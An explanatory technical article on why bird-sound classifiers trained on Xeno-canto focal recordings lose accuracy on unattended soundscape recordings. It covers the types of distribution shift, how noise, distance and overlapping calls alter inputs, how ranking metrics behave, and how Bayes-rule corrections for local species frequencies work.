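# Why pretrained classifiers degrade under extreme covariate and label shift, and how this differs from standard vision shifts

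## The problem, the main example and the terms

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Its developers usually test it on examples held back from the training collection. This test is a poor guide to how it will do on data from elsewhere, because accuracy tends to fall when the data differ from the training data. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. The inputs may look or sound different (covariate shift), and the classes may occur in different proportions (label shift).

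Most research on recovering lost accuracy uses images, and its standard benchmarks test classifiers on blurred photographs or on drawings. In recognising birds by sound, large covariate and label shifts occur together naturally. Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier on recordings of individual birds from around the world and ran it on recordings from unattended microphones in a few places. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy with adaptation methods from image recognition, but some made the classifier worse.

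### The recordings

The training recordings came from Xeno-canto, a public archive where volunteers upload wildlife recordings. Boudiaf and colleagues downloaded their copy on 18 July 2022, when the archive held about 675,000 files covering 10,932 bird species. Xeno-canto (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had passed a million recordings.

These are focal recordings, made by pointing a microphone, usually a directional one, at one bird. Each file is labelled with that bird's species. Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), who built the *BIRB* benchmark on the same archive, describe the labels as weak because the species name applies to the whole file, without times, and the list of background birds may be incomplete or missing. Files run from under a second to several hours. Boudiaf and colleagues therefore cut six-second windows around the strongest peaks of sound, at most five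 per file, and trained on random five-second crops of those windows. This assumes that the strongest sound in the file comes from the labelled bird, which is reasonable for a focal recording but not for almost any other kind.

Volunteers record what they like and where they live, so the archive is a skewed sample of the world's birds. *Birds, bats and beyond* (2024), a review of how to evaluate models of animal sound, finds only a weak correlation between the number of recordings per species and estimated population size. It gives the example of the San Andres vireo, a threatened bird of one Colombian island that two contributors recorded extensively, while several very common seabirds barely appear. The recordings also cluster in rich countries and near large human populations.

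A soundscape is a recording from an unattended, stationary microphone that picks up sound from all directions. Experts then draw a box in time and frequency around each vocalization. Boudiaf and colleagues used seven collections of these annotated recordings. They cut five-second segments around peaks of sound and labeled each segment with every species whose boxes overlapped it.

| Collection | Hours | Species | Labels per segment | Climate | Species with under 50 training examples |
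|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapsucker Woods (New York) | 285 | 96 | 1.5 | Temperate | 3% |
| Sierra Nevada (California) | 33 | 56 | 1.9 | Temperate | 0% |
| Hawai'i | 51 | 27 | 1.5 | Tropical | 44% |
| Powdermill (Pennsylvania) | 6 | 48 | 3.2 | Temperate | 0% |
| Caples (California) | 6 | 78 | 1.4 | Temperate | 10% |
| Colombia | 8 | 63 | 1.4 | Tropical | 6% |
| High Sierras (California) | 34 | 19 | 1.2 | Alpine | 5% |

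The collection with the most species has 96, under 1% of the classifier's list. Powdermill's six hours of recordings are crowded with birdsong because they capture the dawn chorus, when most birds sing at once. The High Sierras recordings are sparse and windy. Species in Hawai'i have the fewest training files, an average of 166 each, compared with 416 for the Sierra Nevada. Boudiaf and colleagues used the High Sierras to choose the settings of each adaptation method and kept the other six collections for testing. Comparing papers requires checking the dataset versions, because Hamer and colleagues include Costa Rica in their Colombian set and list 10,296 labels for the High Sierras, while Boudiaf and colleagues list 14,494.

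Boudiaf and colleagues discarded every segment in which the experts had marked no bird, which limits what any result on these data can show. A microphone in a forest records plenty of wind, insects and silence, but this test would not penalize a classifier for reporting birds in all of it.

Xeno-Canto supplies the source data, and the soundscapes are the target data. The source model is the classifier before anyone adapts it, and it is the baseline that an adapted version has to outperform.

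### What exactly shifts

Write x for an input, here a five-second clip, and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular clip with a particular label, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes which clips occur and how often, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given clip. In the other factoring, p(y) is how common each class is and p(x|y) describes what clips of that class sound like. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, define the named shifts by which factor moves between source and target and which stays put:

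- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. A driving system trained in clear weather meets fog, with the same kinds of object on the road.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. A medical classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients moves to a region where the disease is common.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. The same features of a road surface indicate "safe" when dry and "unsafe" when wet.

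They list a further type, conditional shift, in which p(x|y) changes but p(y) does not. For example, the images labelled "car" might be mostly sedans in training but trucks in use. In all of these types, the source and target share the same set of classes. A species absent from training would be a different problem, which they call semantic shift.

The bird example does not meet the strict definition of label shift, which requires a wren to sound the same in both data sets. A wren in a soundscape is often distant, faint and partly masked by rain.

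It fails the strict definition of covariate shift for a less obvious reason. Suppose for a moment that the recordings of each species did sound the same everywhere and that only the class frequencies changed. Bayes' rule then gives the new label probabilities, with s for source and t for target:

p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) · p_t(y) / p_s(y)

If two species share a call and are equally common in the source data, a clip of that call has probability 0.5 of belonging to either. At a site where one species is nine times as common as the other, the probability for the common species is 0.9. The sound is identical but p(y|x) has changed, which the definition of covariate shift does not allow. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) identifies an exception when the classes never overlap, so that every input could come from only one of them. A change in class frequencies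 then leaves p(y|x) unchanged, and the same data satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. Recordings of distant birds in the rain are far from meeting this condition.

Formally, p(y|x) also changes when annotators have different labeling habits, even if the birds in the recording are the same. For example, a clip with a robin in the foreground and a wren in the background would be labeled "robin" in Xeno-Canto, but "robin" and "wren" in an annotated soundscape.

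The distributions p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) all differ between source and target. González and colleagues remark that the problem becomes essentially unlearnable when none of the four stays fixed. This is true if the distributions can change arbitrarily. But a wren's song keeps much of its pattern of notes under the noise of rain, so a classifier can still recognise a good share of the birds, although the theory doesn't guarantee it.

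Could a weaker assumption fit? Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses one that allows inputs and class frequencies to change together. The ratio of the target distribution to the source distribution must split into a part that depends only on the input and a part that depends only on the label:

p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = h(x) g(y)

Any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. So for a given clip, the odds between two species can change only by a factor that depends on the species and is the same for every clip. Noise and distance probably break this condition. For example, if a distant song loses its high notes and comes to resemble the complete song of another species, the odds change for muffled clips but not for clear ones. Tasche also assumes that anything that can occur in the target data can occur in the source data, which he calls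 a rather strong assumption. Focal recordings, for instance, rarely include a clip of four species singing over wind.

Unlabelled target data do not show which shift is present, either. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish covariate shift from label shift from the data alone. The distinction matters because reweighting the model's probabilities with the formula above is the right correction for a pure label shift but would introduce an error under a pure covariate shift.

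People who work with bird recordings use these terms more loosely. In *BirdSet*, a large benchmark for bird sound, Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) say that covariate and domain shifts occur when training and test inputs have different distributions, often because of recording conditions and devices. Boudiaf and colleagues describe extreme covariate shifts that occur together with extreme label shifts. In this loose sense, covariate shift is any change in the inputs and label shift is any change in how often the classes occur. The bird example has both. The strict sense matters when a method works only if a particular factor stays fixed.

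### One label or many

Most image classifiers do single-label classification: each picture belongs to exactly one class. The network produces a raw score z (a logit) for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

In multi-label classification an input may belong to several classes or to none. The network then treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies the logistic function, or sigmoid, to each score:

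p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c))

Softmax and sigmoids can produce different predictions from the same scores. Suppose three species have scores of −1, −3 and −3. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, a fairly confident prediction of the first species. The sigmoids give 0.27, 0.05 and 0.05, so at a threshold of 0.5 the output is "no bird". Softmax compares the classes with one another, and its probabilities always sum to one. Each sigmoid depends only on its own class's score, so all of them can be close to zero at once.

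Rauch and colleagues observe that classifying focal recordings is typically a single-label problem and classifying soundscapes a multi-label one, so the task changes along with the data. The classifier used by Boudiaf and colleagues has one sigmoid per species but otherwise resembles an image classifier. It converts sound to a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy each frequency carries over time, and passes that to an EfficientNet-B1, a standard image network. Methods from vision research therefore run on bird sound with almost no modification.

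### What an adaptation method may use

Several research fields try to make models cope with a shift, and they differ in which data a method may see and when.

| Setting | Data available | When the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labelled source data, often from several domains; no target data | Before deployment only |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data, together | Before deployment only |
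| Test-time training | Labelled source data first, unlabelled target inputs later | Before deployment, and again on the test inputs before classifying them |
| Test-time adaptation | A pretrained model and unlabelled target inputs | During use, on the inputs it is classifying |
| Source-free domain adaptation | A pretrained model and a set of unlabelled target data | In a separate phase, before a test on held-out target data |

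Test-time training resembles test-time adaptation but requires control over the original training. That training must include an extra task that needs no labels, so that the model can keep training on the same task with test inputs. The last two settings in the table work with any pretrained model. They suit a conservation group that has downloaded a bird classifier and has months of unlabelled audio, but lacks either the 675,000 training files or the computers to use them.

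Test-time adaptation and source-free domain adaptation differ mostly in how they are scored. Test-time adaptation is scored on the same inputs the model has just adapted to. In the source-free setting, Boudiaf and colleagues used 75% of each soundscape collection for adaptation and tested on the remaining 25%. They consider the methods similar enough to work in either setting, and they took methods from both. Scores from the two settings are harder to compare, because a model that does well on inputs it has already adapted to may not do as well on new ones. Maharana and colleagues survey a harder variant, continual test-time adaptation, in which the target keeps changing and the model is never reset.

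### Scoring a ranking

Soundscape studies measure how well a model's scores rank the right answers above the wrong ones, and rarely report plain accuracy. The three common metrics differ in how these rankings are constructed.

Mean average precision over examples (mAP) ranks the species within each segment. For each species present, it computes the fraction of species ranked at or above it that are present, and averages these fractions within each segment, then across segments. Class-wise mean average precision (cmAP) instead ranks all the segments for each species, computes average precision in the same way, and averages the results over species, weighting each equally. ROC-AUC also ranks segments for each species. *MetaPerch* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random positive segment outranks a random negative one, averaged over the species.

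A made-up example shows how they can diverge. Of five segments, four contain a common robin and one contains a rare wren. The table gives the model's scores before and after adaptation.

| Segment | Bird present | Before: robin, wren | After: robin, wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robin | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| 2 | Robin | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| 3 | Robin | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.30 |
| 4 | Robin | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.40 |
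| 5 | Wren | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.20 |

Before adaptation, the correct species ranks first in segments 1, 2 and 5 and second in segments 3 and 4, so mAP is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + 1) / 5 = 0.80. After adaptation, the robin ranks first in all four of its segments and the wren ranks second in its only segment, so mAP rises to 0.90.

If we rank the segments separately for each bird, the robin's average precision rises from 0.89 to 1. The wren's falls from 1 to 0.33, because two robin segments now have higher wren scores than the segment with the wren in it. So cmAP drops from 0.94 to 0.67. The robin's ROC-AUC rises from 0.5 to 1 and the wren's falls from 1 to 0.5, so the mean stays at 0.75. The same adaptation therefore raises mAP, lowers cmAP and leaves mean ROC-AUC unchanged. Someone who monitors a rare species would care about the loss, which mAP doesn't show.

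The robin's average precision of 0.89 and ROC-AUC of 0.5 before adaptation are both correct, although the first looks good and the second is chance. *Towards small and accurate convolutional neural networks for acoustic biodiversity monitoring* (2023) explains that a random classifier always gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5, while its average precision equals the share of segments that contain the class. A random classifier therefore gets a high average precision on common classes. In this tiny sample, a random ranking would give the robin an expected average precision of 0.86.

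Because cmAP weights every species equally, the rank of a single segment can also change it substantially when a species has only two or three vocalizations. Boudiaf and colleagues count only species with at least five vocalizations in the collection.

All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores. *Automatic acoustic detection of birds through deep learning* (2018), which reports on a public bird-detection contest, notes that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so ROC-AUC cannot show whether a stated probability of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. The same is true of mAP and cmAP if the rescaling is the same for every class. If an adaptation divided every probability by ten, all three metrics would stay the same, but an ecologist who logs only detections above 0.5 would log none.

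## How noise, distance and overlapping sounds change the input

The same birdsong can produce very different inputs to a classifier. A focal recording captures the song from close by. An unattended recorder 80 metres away picks up a weaker version, mixed with echoes, wind and other birds.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of everything else in the recording. Engineers usually express it in decibels (dB):

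SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below that the noise is stronger. What counts as noise depends on which species is being surveyed, so a robin's song is noise in a survey of wrens.

Distance lowers the ratio because sound spreads out. In open air the energy of a song covers an expanding sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter of the power at the microphone, a loss of about 6 dB. If the noise at the recorder stays the same, then

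SNR(r) = SNR(r₀) − 20 log₁₀(r / r₀)

Take a song with an SNR of 20 dB at 10 m:

| Distance | SNR | Signal power divided by noise power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 dB | 100 |
| 20 m | 14 dB | 25 |
| 40 m | 8 dB | 6.3 |
| 80 m | 2 dB | 1.6 |
| 160 m | −4 dB | 0.4 |

A recordist who moves from 40 m to 10 m from the source raises the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by 12 dB, and a directional microphone raises it further by rejecting sound from the sides. Turning up the volume doesn't change the SNR, because it amplifies signal and noise equally. Boudiaf and colleagues scaled each training clip to a random volume within a narrow range, which removes most differences in loudness between recordings but leaves their SNRs unchanged.

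### From the bird to the classifier

Spreading affects all frequencies equally, so on its own it would only make a song fainter, but the other losses also change its shape. Priyadarshani, Castro and Marsland (2018) measured these losses in *The impact of environmental factors in birdsong acquisition using automated recorders* by playing 20 calls of 11 New Zealand species through loudspeakers in a forest and on a sports field. Twenty recorders stood in rings at 20, 25, 50, 100 and 120 m. For each recorder, they divided the intensity of the recorded call, including noise, by the intensity of the background between calls. This ratio is 1 when the call adds nothing measurable to the background.

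Air, the ground and vegetation absorb a certain number of decibels per metre, usually more at high frequencies. If absorption is 0.1 dB per metre at the top of a song's range, that part of the song loses another 7 dB between 10 m and 80 m, so its SNR at 80 m is −5 dB instead of 2 dB. The lower notes may still be louder than the noise. In the forest, Priyadarshani and colleagues found that frequencies above 6 to 8 kHz were already very weak at 20 m. At 120 m, the forest recorder captured two harmonics (overtones at multiples of the lowest frequency) of a male kiwi's call, and the recorder on the field captured three or four.

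Even so, calls stood out from the background better in the forest than on the field, though the difference nearly vanished beyond 100 m. The trees may have helped by keeping out the wind, since the weather meter detected none under the canopy. The very low booms of the bittern and the kākāpō, a flightless parrot, carried equally well in both places.

Trees also reflect sound. A reflection that travels 34 m further than the direct sound arrives a tenth of a second later, so a note with a sharp start and end reaches the recorder with a gradual start and a long tail, and a fast trill can blur into a continuous sound. The echoes are copies of the song, so a measurement that counts their power as signal does not capture this blurring, and two recordings with the same SNR can differ greatly in how much of the song's pattern survives.

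Wind makes the loudness of a distant call fluctuate and adds noise, mostly at low frequencies. When winds on the field exceeded 15 km/h, recorders downwind of the loudspeaker captured the calls best, and those upwind missed some entirely. Gusts appeared in the spectrograms as vertical streaks. Raindrops hitting leaves or the recorder's case make short clicks that spread across many frequencies.

The height a bird calls from also affects how well its call carries. Female kiwi calls carried better from 3 m above the ground than from 0.25 m, whereas the calls of the New Zealand robin and the hihi, a small forest songbird, carried better from near the ground. Calls from two species at the same distance can therefore degrade by different amounts, so no single correction for distance would suit both.

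The recorder captures the direct sound along with its echoes and the noise. It samples this mixture a fixed number of times per second, which discards frequencies above half that rate. Boudiaf and colleagues converted their training recordings to 32,000 samples per second, so their classifier receives nothing above 16 kHz. This removes little from forest recordings, because frequencies that high rarely travel far there.

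Their spectrograms have 100 columns per second, or 500 for a five-second clip. An echo that lasts a tenth of a second smears a note across ten extra columns. The spectrogram also discards phase (the position of the sound wave within its cycle), which might have helped separate two sounds at the same frequency.

The network reduces this picture to 1,280 numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score for each species. Training favours whichever features separate the species in focal recordings. If a high harmonic or a crisp onset distinguishes two similar birds in those recordings, the network can come to depend on that cue, which may be missing from a recording made 80 m away in a forest. This mechanism is plausible, but playback experiments measure only whether the classifier names the right bird, not which features it used.

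### Recognition at a distance

In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari (2026) tested BirdNET, a widely used bird-sound classifier, on calls from 20 species. They chose clean ten-second excerpts and silenced the gaps between calls. On a quiet morning in California, they played the excerpts through a loudspeaker and recorded each one at seven distances from 1 to 48 feet (0.3 to 15 m).

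BirdNET ranked the right species first for 19 or 20 of the excerpts at every distance up to 24 feet (7 m). With no information about the location, it ranked the right species first for 18 at 36 feet and 16 at 48 feet. Its average confidence in the right species fell much further, from 0.78 at 1 foot to 0.33 at 48 feet. Many faint calls therefore still ranked first but would probably fall below a confidence threshold of 0.5.

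The result at 48 feet, the longest distance, warrants some caution. Total recorded power fell by 25 dB between 1 and 36 feet, then by another 19 dB between 36 and 48 feet, where spreading alone predicts a drop of 2.5 dB, so something other than distance probably changed. At 48 feet, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari also had to find the calls partly by eye because their automatic alignment had become unreliable. There were only 20 excerpts, one per species, so each mistake changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

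The loudspeaker was quiet, which may help explain why the classifier started failing at only fifteen metres. Its level averaged 67 dB at 1 foot, which spreading would reduce to about 53 dB at 1.5 m. The New Zealand calls, matched to natural volume with an expert's help, averaged about 73 dB at that distance. A 20 dB gap is equivalent to a tenfold difference in distance, so the playback at 48 feet was roughly as faint as one of those birds at 150 m. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have measured loudness differently.

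Pérez-Granados (2023) played the calls of three species to recorders between 10 and 150 m away. According to the summary by Gharibyan and Krishnamachari, BirdNET's recall, the share of calls it detected, averaged 92.2% at distances up to 50 m and 34.9% beyond that. Between 50 and 150 m, a call loses another 9.5 dB to spreading. The decline in recall differed between species, but the type of recorder made no significant difference. *Studying domain shifts in bioacoustic recording style between focal and soundscape recordings* (Perry, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment and one by Michaud and colleagues (2025) as evidence that BirdNET does worse as SNR declines.

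These experiments support distance as a cause of the loss, because each call is the same at every distance. They do not show how quickly performance would decline with distance for a classifier trained only on focal recordings. Boudiaf and colleagues learned from BirdNET's developers that its public versions had also been trained on soundscapes, including many of the test sets Boudiaf and colleagues used, so its training data already contained many distant birds. A classifier trained without soundscapes could fail at shorter distances.

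### Comparing the two kinds of recording

Measuring the SNR of a field recording requires first marking where the bird is, so Perry and colleagues looked for differences that a program could measure in unlabelled audio. They applied acoustic indices, formulas that ecologists devised to summarise how much is going on in a recording, to seven regions from the *BirdSet* benchmark. For each region, they randomly drew 2,000 focal clips and 2,000 soundscape clips, each five seconds long.

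One of the indices, the Ecoacoustic Global Complexity Index, consists of two numbers, entropy and complexity. Both are calculated from how well the sound wave at one moment predicts the wave over the next 256 samples, or 8 milliseconds. Entropy is high when the wave is unpredictable. Complexity is low for both pure noise and perfect regularity, and higher in between. A simple classifier (a support vector machine) using only these two numbers told focal clips from soundscape clips with an average accuracy of 83.33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

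Average entropy was lower in the soundscapes of five regions and higher in those of Peru and Powdermill. Noisier recordings can have lower entropy because wind noise is mostly at low frequencies, where the wave changes slowly and is easier to predict. Perry and colleagues suggest that Peru and Powdermill differ because their recorders ran when many birds were singing at once. Another index, which measures how sharply intensity changes between neighbouring parts of the spectrogram, was lower in the soundscapes of all seven regions. Echoes and steady noise would both lower it.

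The two kinds of recording still differed clearly when Perry and colleagues kept only soundscape clips with a single labelled bird, so overlap does not explain the whole difference. The accuracy of 83.33% does not isolate the effect of recording style, however. The focal clips came from many places and the soundscapes from a few sites, so the program may have learned to recognise the sites. The training and test clips were a random split of the same sample, so it may even have learned the sound of particular recorders. Perry and colleagues acknowledge the site problem and call for recordings of both styles at the same place.

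If these indices measure what makes soundscapes hard to classify, clips with more extreme values should produce more errors. Perry and colleagues tested this with Perch, a Google classifier trained mainly on Xeno-canto. For each soundscape clip, they computed the binary cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the classifier gives a low probability to a species that is present or a high probability to one that is absent. They computed the rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, between this loss and each index.

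The indices predicted the loss poorly. Across all clips, no correlation in any region had a magnitude above 0.27. Among clips with one labelled bird, magnitudes exceeded 0.15 only in the High Sierras and Powdermill. In the High Sierras the loss rose as entropy fell (−0.42), and in Powdermill it rose as complexity fell (−0.48). Both results fit the expectation, since the soundscapes there had lower values than the focal clips. A linear model with all the indices explained 29% of the variation in loss at Powdermill but under 2% at Sapsucker Woods.

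Perry and colleagues suggest that Perch may be more robust to the change in recording style than they expected. The indices may also measure the wrong thing, since they describe the whole clip, while recognition depends on how far one bird stands out from the other sounds. A loud wren in a gale and a faint wren in a light breeze could have the same SNR and very different indices. The weak correlations are therefore compatible with the strong effect of distance in the playback experiments.

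### When birds overlap

A soundscape often contains several birds at once, and a louder one can hide a quieter one if they use the same frequencies at the same time. Imagine a distant bird whose whistle rises from 2 to 5 kHz at 40 dB, while a nearer bird trills between 3 and 4 kHz at 60 dB. The background is at 20 dB. In a very coarse spectrogram, the mixture looks like this:

| Frequency | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
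|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kHz | 20 | 20 | 20 | **40** |
| 4 kHz | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 kHz | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 kHz | **40** | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The whistle passes through 3 kHz at 0.2 seconds and 4 kHz at 0.3 seconds, where the trill has 100 times its power. On average the powers add, so the whistle raises those two cells only from 60 dB to 60.04 dB, which leaves the picture practically unchanged. The whistle's first and last notes still appear as separate spots, but the rising line that might have identified the species is gone. If the whistle had started above the trill, at 5 kHz, the two calls would have occupied different cells and both would have remained visible.

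Adding more noise to the whole clip would first hide the faintest parts of every call, whereas a second bird's call replaces part of the first bird's song with its own pattern.

Xeno-canto's incomplete lists of background birds can also cause training to lower the score of a species that is present. The earlier clip, with a robin in the foreground and a wren behind it, is labelled only "robin". Training changes each species' score in proportion to y − p, where p is the current probability and y is 1 if the label lists the species and 0 if it does not. If the classifier gives the wren a probability of 0.6, y − p is −0.6 and the wren's score falls, whereas a complete label would make y − p equal to 0.4 and raise the score.

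Over many such clips, the classifier learns how often recordists label background birds. If they list a background wren in 30% of the clips where it is audible, and those clips sound no different from the rest, the training loss is lowest when the classifier predicts a probability of 0.3 for the wren, even though one is singing in every clip. If the developers train on foreground labels alone, the loss is lowest at a prediction of zero. Either way, the classifier learns to give low scores to faint birds behind louder ones, which are very common in soundscapes.

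Boudiaf and colleagues may have increased this problem by cutting their test segments around peaks of sound. A faint bird singing alone may not produce a peak, but it can still enter the test when a louder sound occurs at the same moment. Faint birds therefore probably overlap with other sounds more often in the test than in the forest.

### Windows with no bird

A soundscape window may also contain no labelled bird. In the random samples of Perry and colleagues, 68% of the Sapsucker Woods clips had none, compared with 55% in the High Sierras, about 30% in both Hawai'i and the Sierra Nevada, and 3% in Powdermill. Focal training data includes few such examples, because each file was chosen for a bird it contains.

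Wind and insects can trigger detections, even though the classifier can in principle give every species a low score. *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (2025), a case study from Doñana in Spain, notes that false positives increase at BirdNET's default threshold of 0.1 because BirdNET assigns low-confidence detections to background noise. Its experiments compare this threshold with 0.6. The higher threshold removes many of those false detections, but it can also remove a correct detection of a distant bird if its confidence has dropped to 0.3.

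Empty windows can change a measured result considerably. Suppose that ten windows contain a wren and the classifier gives them its ten highest wren scores, for an average precision of 1. Now add a few hundred empty windows, ten of which contain a squeaking branch and get higher wren scores than the real wrens. The average precision for the wren drops to 0.33, although the classifier's scores for the original ten windows have not changed.

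### Does overlap explain which sites are hard?

In the study by Perry and colleagues, the number of labelled species was by far the best predictor of loss. Its correlation with Perch's loss ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the seven regions. Part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of the loss, so it is weaker evidence that overlap causes errors than it appears.

The loss is an average over all the species on a region's list. If the list has 50 species, and each species present adds 1 to the total while each absent species adds 0.01, a clip with one species has a loss of 0.030 and a clip with three has a loss of 0.069. The loss more than doubles even though the classifier recognises each species equally well in both clips.

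The empty clips also contribute to the correlation. They all had a loss of 0.693 (ln 2), which is the loss of a classifier that gives every species a probability of 0.5. A classifier that gave every species a probability near zero would have a loss near zero on these clips, so a constant this high probably comes from the way the loss was computed. When Perry and colleagues removed the empty clips, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.67 at Sapsucker Woods, from 0.77 to 0.44 in the High Sierras and from 0.70 to 0.43 in the combined set from Colombia and Costa Rica. These three regions have the most empty clips. The correlation hardly changed in Peru and Powdermill, which have the fewest.

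The scores that Boudiaf and colleagues report for their source model allow a different comparison, from site to site:

| Collection | Labels per segment | mAP (%) | cmAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Sierras | 1.2 | 63.8 | 46.9 |
| Caples | 1.4 | 48.7 | 41.8 |
| Colombia | 1.4 | 46.6 | 38.5 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 1.5 | 53.0 | 33.7 |
| Hawai'i | 1.5 | 51.8 | 33.2 |
| Sierra Nevada | 1.9 | 56.2 | 36.4 |
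| Powdermill | 3.2 | 50.9 | 33.0 |

Overlap alone does not explain how the sites rank by mAP. Powdermill has the most overlap, yet the model scores 50.9 there and 46.6 in Colombia, where segments have fewer than half as many labels.

Part of Powdermill's lead is an artefact, however, because a random ranking is more likely to put a correct species near the top when a segment contains more species. If the model ranks only the species found in each collection, random scores would give Powdermill an mAP of about 14 and Colombia about 8, a difference larger than Powdermill's lead.

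The class-wise scores fit the overlap explanation much better. Powdermill has the lowest cmAP and the High Sierras the highest, and the rank correlation between cmAP and labels per segment is −0.87. Random scores would earn a higher cmAP at Powdermill than at most of the other sites, so chance does not explain this pattern. However, there are only seven sites, and they differ in much more than overlap. A better test would remove only the overlap. The closest to this is an experiment by Boudiaf and colleagues on single-species segments, which they designed to compare adaptation methods.

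The source model does not consistently do worse at noisier sites either. Boudiaf and colleagues describe the High Sierras recordings as having very low SNR because of the wind, yet the model does best there on both metrics. This may be partly because the test includes only birds that an expert could still find in the recording, so the birds hardest to detect over the wind were left out. The High Sierras recordings also have the least overlap between sounds and only 19 species, the fewest of any collection.

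## How location changes which classes appear and how often

A site's species list can cause a classifier to make errors even when the recordings are clean. Boudiaf and colleagues' classifier covers 10,932 species, but each soundscape collection contains only 19 to 96 of them, with the most at Sapsucker Woods.

A change of location causes three problems. The classifier can report species that don't live at the site. The species that do live there occur in different proportions from the training data. Some of those species also have so few training recordings that the classifier never learned them well. In Hawai'i, 12 of the 27 species (44%) have fewer than 50 recordings. A good list of local species and their frequencies helps with the first two problems, but it can't make up for the lack of recordings.

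### Species that do not live at the site

A tiny error rate adds up over thousands of species. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives each absent species a probability above the detection threshold in one of every 100,000 clips. An hour of audio contains 720 five-second clips, so the 10,836 species absent from Sapsucker Woods would together produce about 78 false detections an hour. At the same error rate, a program that reported only the 96 local species would produce fewer than one. Real errors would be less evenly spread, because most would probably involve foreign species that sound like local ones.

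With softmax, absent species also take probability away from the species that are present. If a clip gets 0.3 for a local wren, 0.1 for a local sparrow and 0.6 for a wren from another continent, removing the foreign wren and rescaling gives 0.75 for the local wren and 0.25 for the sparrow. With sigmoids, removing the foreign wren does not change the other two probabilities.

Two of the three usual metrics, cmAP and ROC-AUC, can't measure this problem. They leave out a species that never occurs, however often the classifier reports it, because it has no positive segments. The species affects mAP only if the evaluators keep it in the ranking, where placing it above the only species present in a segment cuts that segment's score from 1 to 0.5.

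A species can also seem to be missing because two lists name it differently. Xeno-canto and the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which supplied most of the soundscapes, use different taxonomies, and both taxonomies change at least once a year as ornithologists split and merge species. Hamer and colleagues matched the two lists semi-automatically and gave up on four species, including the red-eyed vireo. If one list splits a species that the other does not, the same song can have different labels in the source and target data.

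### Correcting for different proportions

The correction for changed frequencies follows from Bayes' rule. In the source data,

p_s(y|x) = p_s(x|y) p_s(y) / p_s(x)

and the same equation holds in the target data with t in place of s. Under strict label shift each species sounds the same in both, so p_s(x|y) = p_t(x|y). Solving the source equation for this shared term and inserting it into the target equation gives

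p_t(y|x) = [p_s(x) / p_t(x)] · p_s(y|x) · p_t(y) / p_s(y)

The bracket has the same value for every species in a given clip, so it drops out:

p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) · p_t(y) / p_s(y)

To apply this, multiply each probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Suppose two species were equally common in training, and the second is nine times as common at the site:

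| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Frequency in training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency at the site | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability × new / old frequency | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| After rescaling | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The classifier preferred A, but B is six times as likely.

A classifier with sigmoids needs a slightly different version, because it asks a yes-or-no question about each species. The correction then multiplies the odds of "yes", which is the same as adding a constant to the species' score. If π_s and π_t are the shares of source and target clips that contain the species,

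new score = z + log[π_t / (1 − π_t)] − log[π_s / (1 − π_s)]

If a species appears in one of every 10,000 training clips but one of every 20 clips at the site, the constant is about 6.3. Adding it raises a score of −5 (a probability of 0.007) to 1.3 (a probability of 0.78). When the shift is this large, the correction can outweigh most of the evidence in the audio, so a bad estimate of π_t causes large errors.

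The sigmoid version of the correction also needs a stronger assumption. Recordings with the species must sound the same in both places, and so must those without it. But recordings without a wren, for example, contain whatever else is audible at the site, which changes with the local birds. The correction is therefore only approximate, even if every species sounds as it did in training.

### What the correction does to the metrics

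The constant is the same for every segment, so it can't change how a species' segments rank, and cmAP and ROC-AUC are unchanged. It can change mAP a great deal, because mAP depends on how species rank against one another within a segment. For example, a segment might have a probability of 0.30 for species A and 0.20 for species B. If the correction divides A's odds by ten and triples B's, the probabilities become 0.04 and 0.43, and B now ranks above A. The correction also changes which detections pass a fixed threshold.

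Under softmax, the rescaling factor varies from segment to segment, so with three or more classes, two segments with similar scores for a species can swap ranks. This may change cmAP and ROC-AUC slightly.

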